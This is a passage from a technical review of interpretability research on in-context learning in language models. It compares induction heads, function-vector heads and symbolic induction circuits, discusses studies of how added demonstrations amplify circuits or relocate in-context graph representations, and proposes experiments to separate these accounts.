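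Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction helps a head learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the finding that induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, though it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads perform induction along with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how much harm it does to remove function-vector heads with low induction scores.

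Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidate, but the timing is only a correlation. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model can show whether the model needs it, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop. To test whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

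### Training a model to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, by contrast, tried to encourage induction during training by inserting short snippets into ordinary text. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, half of the text samples had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps on the same amount of data, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

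The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list.

| Parameters | Shots | Natural text only | Repeated snippets | Reversed snippets | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.13 billion | 10 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 1 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
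| 1 billion | 1 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The largest model trained only on natural text had the best one-shot and ten-shot scores, and it gained the most from the extra nine demonstrations. At 0.5 billion parameters, training on repeated snippets gave the best one-shot score but the worst ten-shot score, so the ranking of the training methods depended on the number of shots there, contrary to what Sabry and Belz say.

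On 14 standard benchmarks, neither the snippets nor the number of demonstrations (one or three) made much difference. This is weak evidence that neither matters, because the models scored close to chance on several of the benchmarks. With three demonstrations, they scored between 47 and 51% on Winogrande, which offers two choices per question.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the signs of induction is not enough to improve few-shot performance. Their results at the two smaller model sizes support this, since the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number without consistently improving accuracy. At one billion parameters, however, the model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads and was also more accurate, which if anything suggests that stronger induction helps. The snippet-trained models were also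 worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, which could have lowered their accuracy for reasons unrelated to induction.

The researchers also removed the strongest induction head in each layer. At one billion parameters, this lowered ten-shot accuracy by 19.5% of its original value in the model trained on natural text and by 14.5% in the model trained with repeated snippets. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%. So models with visible induction heads can depend on them to different degrees. But this ablation didn't exclude function-vector heads, so it has the same weakness as Crosbie and Shutova's. The results were also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

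### Induction over roles

The two kinds of head may look so different because the standard induction score only detects exact repetition. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads in Llama3-70B that perform induction on more abstract patterns. Each prompt contained two demonstrations of a pattern of random words, such as "cup tree cup" and "blue road blue", followed by an incomplete third, "lamp seven". The answer is "lamp", because the third word repeats the first (the pattern ABA). In other prompts, the third word repeated the second (ABB). The model answered 95% of the prompts correctly.

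An ordinary induction head is no use here, because "seven" hasn't appeared before. Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each demonstration and mark the third word with its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the demonstrations and predict the role that comes next, here A.
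3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the query and copy it.

To distinguish heads that carry a word's role from heads that carry the word itself, the researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one kind of pair, the third word of each demonstration was the same in both prompts but had a different role. Patching the output of a head that carries the role should make the model follow the other prompt's pattern. In the other kind of pair, the pattern stayed the same but the query's two words were swapped, which should affect only heads that carry the word itself. The two tests identified different heads, in the expected layers and positions.

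The researchers then removed each group of heads, starting with the highest-scoring. For all three groups, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. This is strong evidence that each stage is necessary for this task, though they tested only 20 prompts and one model. The first two groups also kept some information about the particular words, so their roles aren't fully abstract.

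Heads' symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82) but barely with their ordinary induction scores (0.13). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, a function vector is the result of induction over roles, and these heads would connect the two accounts.

The 0.82 correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Both scores measure how a head's output at the last token affects the answer, and the researchers calculated both on the same two patterns, so the method partly accounts for the high correlation. Finding the same heads on capitals or antonyms would be more convincing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* offers a second candidate for the bridge. It found heads in off-by-one addition that are structured like induction heads but write the function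 "add one" instead of copying a token. Each head contributes a different part of the function, and similar heads appear in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

### What is left to disagree about

Olsson's results conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's mostly because the two studies use different measures. The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova probably has more to do with the missing control and the choice of tasks. Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks have answers that appear in the prompt, which suits a head that copies. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include translation and naming the country a park is in, where the right answer may not appear in the prompt.

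Even on classification, what induction heads seem to do depends on what is measured. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, recorded whether Llama3-8B's answer was one of the demonstrated labels as well as whether it was right. Removing the heads that contribute most to recognising the set of labels cut the share of such answers from nearly 100% to about 20%, and removing induction heads had a similar effect. This suggests that induction heads mainly get the model to answer with one of the labels. But Crosbie and Shutova compared only the permitted labels, and removing induction heads still reduced accuracy to about chance on several tasks. With invented labels, induction heads must therefore also help the model choose between the labels, or overlap with heads that do.

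It is still unclear whether the important heads carry a description of the task or look up an answer for the particular query. Classifying them as induction heads or function-vector heads doesn't resolve this, because Gao and Gao's reader heads match on class instead of exact tokens, so they could have low induction scores and high function-vector scores while looking up answers.

A more specific ablation could settle this. Researchers would take the heads with the largest effect on few-shot answers, whatever they are called, and replace their outputs at the last token with an average. The average would come either from other prompts for the same task, with different queries but labels assigned in the same way, or from prompts for different tasks.

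| Replacement | If the heads carry the task | If the heads look up the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the same task | Little harm | Large drop |
| Average for other tasks | Large drop | Large drop |

The experiment should include both invented labels and answers that don't appear in the prompt, since the result may differ between them. It should remove the two kinds of head separately and together, in case one kind takes over when the other is removed. Most of these ablations used ten or fewer demonstrations, so the experiment should also run with anywhere from a few demonstrations to several hundred, and record the margin along with the total probability of the permitted labels.

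## Do more demonstrations strengthen one circuit or change the computation?

A model has the same weights with ten demonstrations as with one, so every attention head that helps at ten shots was already present at one. Its accuracy can still rise from almost nothing to almost perfect. There are three simple explanations for what changes inside the model, and more than one may be true:

- **Amplification:** heads that did the task weakly with one demonstration do it more strongly with ten.
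- **Recruitment:** heads that contributed nothing with one demonstration start to contribute.
- **Relocation:** the model already has the information it needs, and further demonstrations move it to directions in the residual stream that later layers can read.

Patching activations from a ten-shot run into a one-shot run can help to tell these apart.

| Explanation | When copying should restore ten-shot accuracy |
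|---|---|
| Amplification | Even with only the heads that already mattered at one shot |
| Recruitment | Only if the copy includes heads that matter at ten shots but not at one |
| Relocation | Only if the copy includes the moved information, although the one-shot run already contains it in another form |

Relocation also predicts that a probe trained at one shot count will do worse at another.

### The same heads, with larger effects

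Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked a three-stage circuit from zero to ten demonstrations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues had found this circuit for patterns such as ABA and ABB. Abstraction heads mark roles in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it.

Wessel used three smaller models because large models solve this task after two demonstrations, which leaves little to observe. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA patterns correctly with one demonstration, 93% with four and 99% with ten. With one demonstration, Llama 3.1-8B completed 60% correctly and Qwen 3-4B completed 27%.

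Wessel scored each head by patching its output between paired prompts, as Yang, Campbell and colleagues had done. The score is the resulting change, in nats, in the logit difference between the two candidate answers. The table tracks the scores of individual heads, averaged over both rules.

| Head | 1 shot | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, top abstraction head | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
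| Gemma, top symbolic induction head | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma, top retrieval head | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama, a leading symbolic induction head | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen, top symbolic induction head | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

In Gemma, each stage had the same top-scoring head at every shot count, and that head's score grew by a factor of four to eight. Four of the five best symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, as did three of the five best heads in each of the other stages. Two unrelated rankings of Gemma's 208 heads would have an average of only 0.12 heads in common in their top fives. Llama's ranking was about as stable. This is good evidence that more demonstrations amplify one circuit in those two models.

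Qwen fits the single-circuit account less well. Only one abstraction head, one symbolic induction head and three retrieval heads stayed in its top five at every shot count. Wessel attributes this to reshuffling among the leading heads. But even in the top ten, only four symbolic induction heads persisted, and the best one had a smaller effect at ten shots than at one. The head ranked second at ten shots had not been in the top five before. Qwen seems likely to recruit some new heads as demonstrations are added, or at least to spread the computation over more heads.

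Wessel computed the Gemma scores using only prompts that the model answered correctly. At one shot, these are a small minority of the ABA prompts, so the one-shot scores may overstate how well the circuit usually works. A symbolic induction head's score can also grow while its output stays the same, because the head affects the answer through the retrieval heads, which can respond more strongly to that output.

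The pattern extended to a second task in Gemma, letter-string analogies (if "a b c" becomes "a b d", what does "d e f" become?). The same symbolic induction and retrieval heads scored highest, and their scores grew with more demonstrations, but different heads did the abstraction.

### Copying activations from ten shots

Wessel then copied the heads' ten-shot outputs into shorter prompts. The one-shot prompts contained the ten-shot prompt's last demonstration and its query, and the zero-shot prompts contained only the query. The table gives percent accuracy on ABA patterns.

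| Model and shots | Unpatched | Symbolic induction heads | Retrieval heads | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0 | 1 | 31 | 18 | 56 | 1 |
| Gemma, 1 | 17 | 71 | 67 | 88 | 9 |
| Llama, 0 | 3 | 36 | 48 | 72 | 5 |
| Llama, 1 | 60 | 83 | 85 | 95 | 67 |
| Qwen, 0 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen, 1 | 27 | 83 | 86 | 96 | 30 |

A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations for abstraction heads to mark, so "all stages" means the other two. In Gemma, these comprise only seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads. The model gave the same two-word query an ABA completion when the activations were copied from an ABA prompt and an ABB completion when they were copied from an ABB prompt.

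Because the two prompts share a query, the retrieval heads might be carrying over the answer itself. Wessel therefore repeated the one-shot test with ten-shot prompts that followed the same rule but used entirely different words, and copied only the symbolic induction heads. Accuracy still reached 54% in Gemma, 83% in Llama and 56% in Qwen. These gains can't come from carrying over the answer, so the heads must carry some information about the rule. Matching words worked better in Gemma and Qwen, so part of what the heads carry in those models is tied to the particular words.

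This experiment provides limited evidence about recruitment, because Wessel selected the heads for the zero-shot test by their scores at ten shots, and copying the output of a newly recruited head would also have helped. The patching shows that later layers can use the ten-shot signal without the demonstrations that produced it. The evidence against recruitment comes from the stable rankings.

### Replacing the demonstrations with a vector

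Wessel also built a function vector for each rule by summing the average ten-shot outputs of 29 heads in Gemma. The table shows the results of adding these vectors to zero-shot prompts at layer 12.

| Condition | ABA (%) | ABB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector | 86 | 89 |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65 | 89 |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13 | 29 |
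| Random vector of the same length | 0 | 1 |

The vector can largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs its retrieval heads to produce a word from the rule.

However, these results come from multiplying the vector by 25. Without scaling, the vector raised accuracy on ABA patterns only from 1% to 2%, and multiplying it by 100 instead of 25 reduced accuracy to 22%. The cross-shot patches are better evidence about ordinary prompts because they don't rescale the model's activations.

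Wessel concludes that demonstrations supply input to a circuit that exists before the model sees any of them. This fits the Bayesian view, but it doesn't count against the learning view, because von Oswald's construction also uses the same heads no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

### A map that forms in context

Relocation is easier to study when researchers know exactly what the model has to represent. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a hidden four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words from a random walk on the grid, where each word is a neighbour of the one before, and measured how much probability the model assigned to valid next words.

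They also measured whether the model's internal vectors came to resemble the grid, using the Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i in the recent part of the walk. The energy is low when neighbouring words on the grid have similar vectors. As the walk grew longer, the energy fell, and a plot of the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most came to look like the grid. Accuracy began to rise quickly just after the energy reached its minimum. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

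A preliminary causal test changed the last word's vector along those two directions to match the average vector of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random change. Using three directions raised this to 68%. So these directions have at least some effect on the answer.

A reply from 2026, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so an induction head can find a valid next word by copying whatever followed the current word earlier. No map is necessary. Removing heads from Llama-3.1-8B supported this:

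| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Grid visible in the vectors? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

On this account, the map is a by-product of previous-token heads, which add some information about the preceding word to each word's vector. In a walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so over many steps each word's average vector picks up some information about all its neighbours. When the researchers took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, a single round produced a grid.

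As the reply acknowledges, the by-product explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The most important result here is that the grid survived the removal of the induction heads while accuracy fell by more than half, so a model can represent the grid well and still predict the next word poorly. Park's causal test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because changing the vector could also change which word the induction heads look up.

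### A map that the model doesn't use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* describes a task that copying can't solve. After the walk, the prompt included up to ten word pairs in which the second word was two rows below the first on the grid. The model had to apply this rule to a new word. The best open models reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid and did worse on larger grids.

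Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The maps had also formed as usual during the walk, but the same words reflected the grid less faithfully when they appeared in the example pairs. The structure seems not to have carried over from the walk to the pairs.

Even predicting the next step could fail for a similar reason. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models usually continued a walk correctly when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the maps were about equally good in both cases.

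### Adding demonstrations from other maps

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) asked whether demonstrations could close this gap. Each demonstration is a solved problem with a walk, a few example pairs, a question and its answer. The words are names of fruit, and every demonstration puts them in new places, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier one.

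Going from zero to 32 demonstrations improved accuracy on all five graphs in three Qwen3 models, with smaller gains as the number approached 32. Demonstrations with graphs of a different shape also helped. *Language Models Struggle* had earlier tried three demonstrations without success, but it used other models and repeated the same map.

Matsutani and colleagues then trained linear probes to recover the graph from the fruits' vectors in the query's walk. Each probe gives every fruit a position in a plane and predicts that fruits close together are neighbours. Its score is the probability that it places a random pair of neighbours closer together than a random pair of non-neighbours, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also measured the overlap between different probes' planes, which is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four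 grid.

| Measure | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested at 0 shots | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained and tested at 16 shots | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained at 0 shots, tested at 16 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained at 16 shots, tested at 32 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Overlap of planes, 0 and 16 shots | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Overlap of planes, 16 and 32 shots | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The model therefore represents the graph about equally well with or without demonstrations, but along different directions. These directions change mostly with the first demonstrations and have nearly stopped changing by 16. The zero-shot probe still scores 0.66 at 16 shots, well above chance, so some of the information remains along the original directions.

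We should expect the vectors to move somewhat as demonstrations are added. Earlier demonstrations affect how the model represents later ones, and Bakalova and colleagues found that the immediately preceding one has the strongest influence. A query that follows 16 demonstrations also has much more context than one that follows none. Unrelated text of the same length might move the vectors too, and the probe results alone don't show that the movement helps.

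### Erasing the graph

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the model uses the graph by erasing it. At every layer, they removed the part of each fruit's vector that lay in the probe's plane, then trained a new probe, repeating this for 20 rounds. As a control, they removed equally large parts in random directions. The table shows how much each kind of erasure lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats.

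| Model and grid | Graph, 0 shots | Random, 0 shots | Graph, 16 shots | Random, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 × 4 | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 × 4 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 × 4 | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 × 5 | −0.022 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.018 |

Matsutani and colleagues subtract the random effect from the graph effect at zero shots and at 16 shots. For Qwen3-4B, the difference rises from −0.104 to +0.054. It rises in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the rise is statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the graph.

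But the rise comes largely from the control, random erasure, which did less harm at 16 shots than at zero in all 15 combinations. The harm from erasing the graph grew in eight combinations and shrank in seven. Demonstrations seem to make the answer more robust to damage in general, with damage to the graph a partial exception. This is evidence that the models rely more on the graph in relative terms, but only some cases, such as Qwen3-14B on the three-by-five grid, show a clear increase in absolute terms. The effects are also small, since a loss of 0.106 nats makes the right answer about 10% less probable. The erasure was incomplete, and new probes at layer 36 of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.7 afterwards.

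Two other results from the same work suggest how demonstrations might help. With more demonstrations, the model's representations of the fruits in the query's example pairs, where the earlier failures had appeared, reflected the graph more closely. At 16 shots, the final position also attended more to the walk relative to the example pairs.

### A shortcut in the task

The models could also improve without using the graph. On the four-by-four grid, the six example pairs and the query contain 13 of the 16 fruits. No fruit is the answer to two questions, and none of the 13 is the right answer, so a model that rules them out has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the remaining three.

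Shuffling the query's walk, which scrambles which fruits appear as neighbours, lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly. Much of their improvement must therefore come from elimination, as Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge. But with demonstrations the models also chose correctly among the three remaining fruits more often than chance, which elimination alone can't explain.

The evidence of using the graph is stronger for GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Shuffling the walk clearly hurt their performance, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations and almost no room for written reasoning. But the researchers couldn't probe or erase anything inside these models, so the evidence of relocation comes from other models.

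### Do the findings conflict?

Wessel and Matsutani and colleagues measured different things. Wessel identified which heads affect the answer, and these stayed the same as the context grew. Matsutani and colleagues measured where information lies in the vectors that such heads take as input, and this changed. The tasks also differ, since completing ABA requires a rule with two roles, whereas the graph task requires a map of 15 to 25 words.

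Relocation could cause amplification. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vector has two entries and a head reads only the first. The signal is (0.1, 0.99) before the demonstrations and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. Its length is about 1 in both cases, so probes trained separately for each would detect it equally well, but the head's input has grown eightfold. A researcher who scored heads would report that the same head had become more active, while one who trained probes would report that the representation had moved.

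There are already examples of fixed heads that respond to changing vectors. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads in later layers that learn from the prompt which earlier tokens to attend to. In the proposed mechanism, other heads first bring in information about the preceding context, which changes what the induction heads have to match. The repeat gate in the label-retrieval circuit works similarly, by changing the query vectors of the heads that read labels.

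### An experiment that could separate them

A joint experiment would apply both methods to the same prompts. For the ABA task, researchers would choose heads by their one-shot scores, to exclude recruited heads. They would then replace the chosen heads' outputs in one-shot prompts, varying the direction of the output separately from its size.

| Output given to the heads | If the signal only grows | If it only changes direction |
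|---|---|---|
| One-shot direction, ten-shot size | Large gain | Little gain |
| Ten-shot direction, one-shot size | Little gain | Large gain |

If neither replacement helped, but adding the heads that matter only at ten shots did, that would suggest that the model recruits additional heads as the number of demonstrations grows. Running the same test on the inputs to these heads would show whether the growth in their output starts with a change of direction in earlier layers.

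For the graph task, researchers would copy the vectors of the query's walk from a 16-shot run into the matching positions of a zero-shot run with the same walk. If relocation makes the map usable, accuracy should rise. It should not rise when the copied vectors come from a 16-shot run with a shuffled walk, or from a run in which unrelated text replaces the demonstrations. The prompt would also need to contain few enough example pairs that elimination leaves many candidates.

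Both halves should extend to several hundred demonstrations, since Wessel stopped at ten and Matsutani and colleagues at 32. Amplification can't continue indefinitely if heads have a nearly fixed amount of attention to distribute, as the label-reading heads seemed to have between 12 and 18 demonstrations. Any further gains would have to come from additional heads or better representations.
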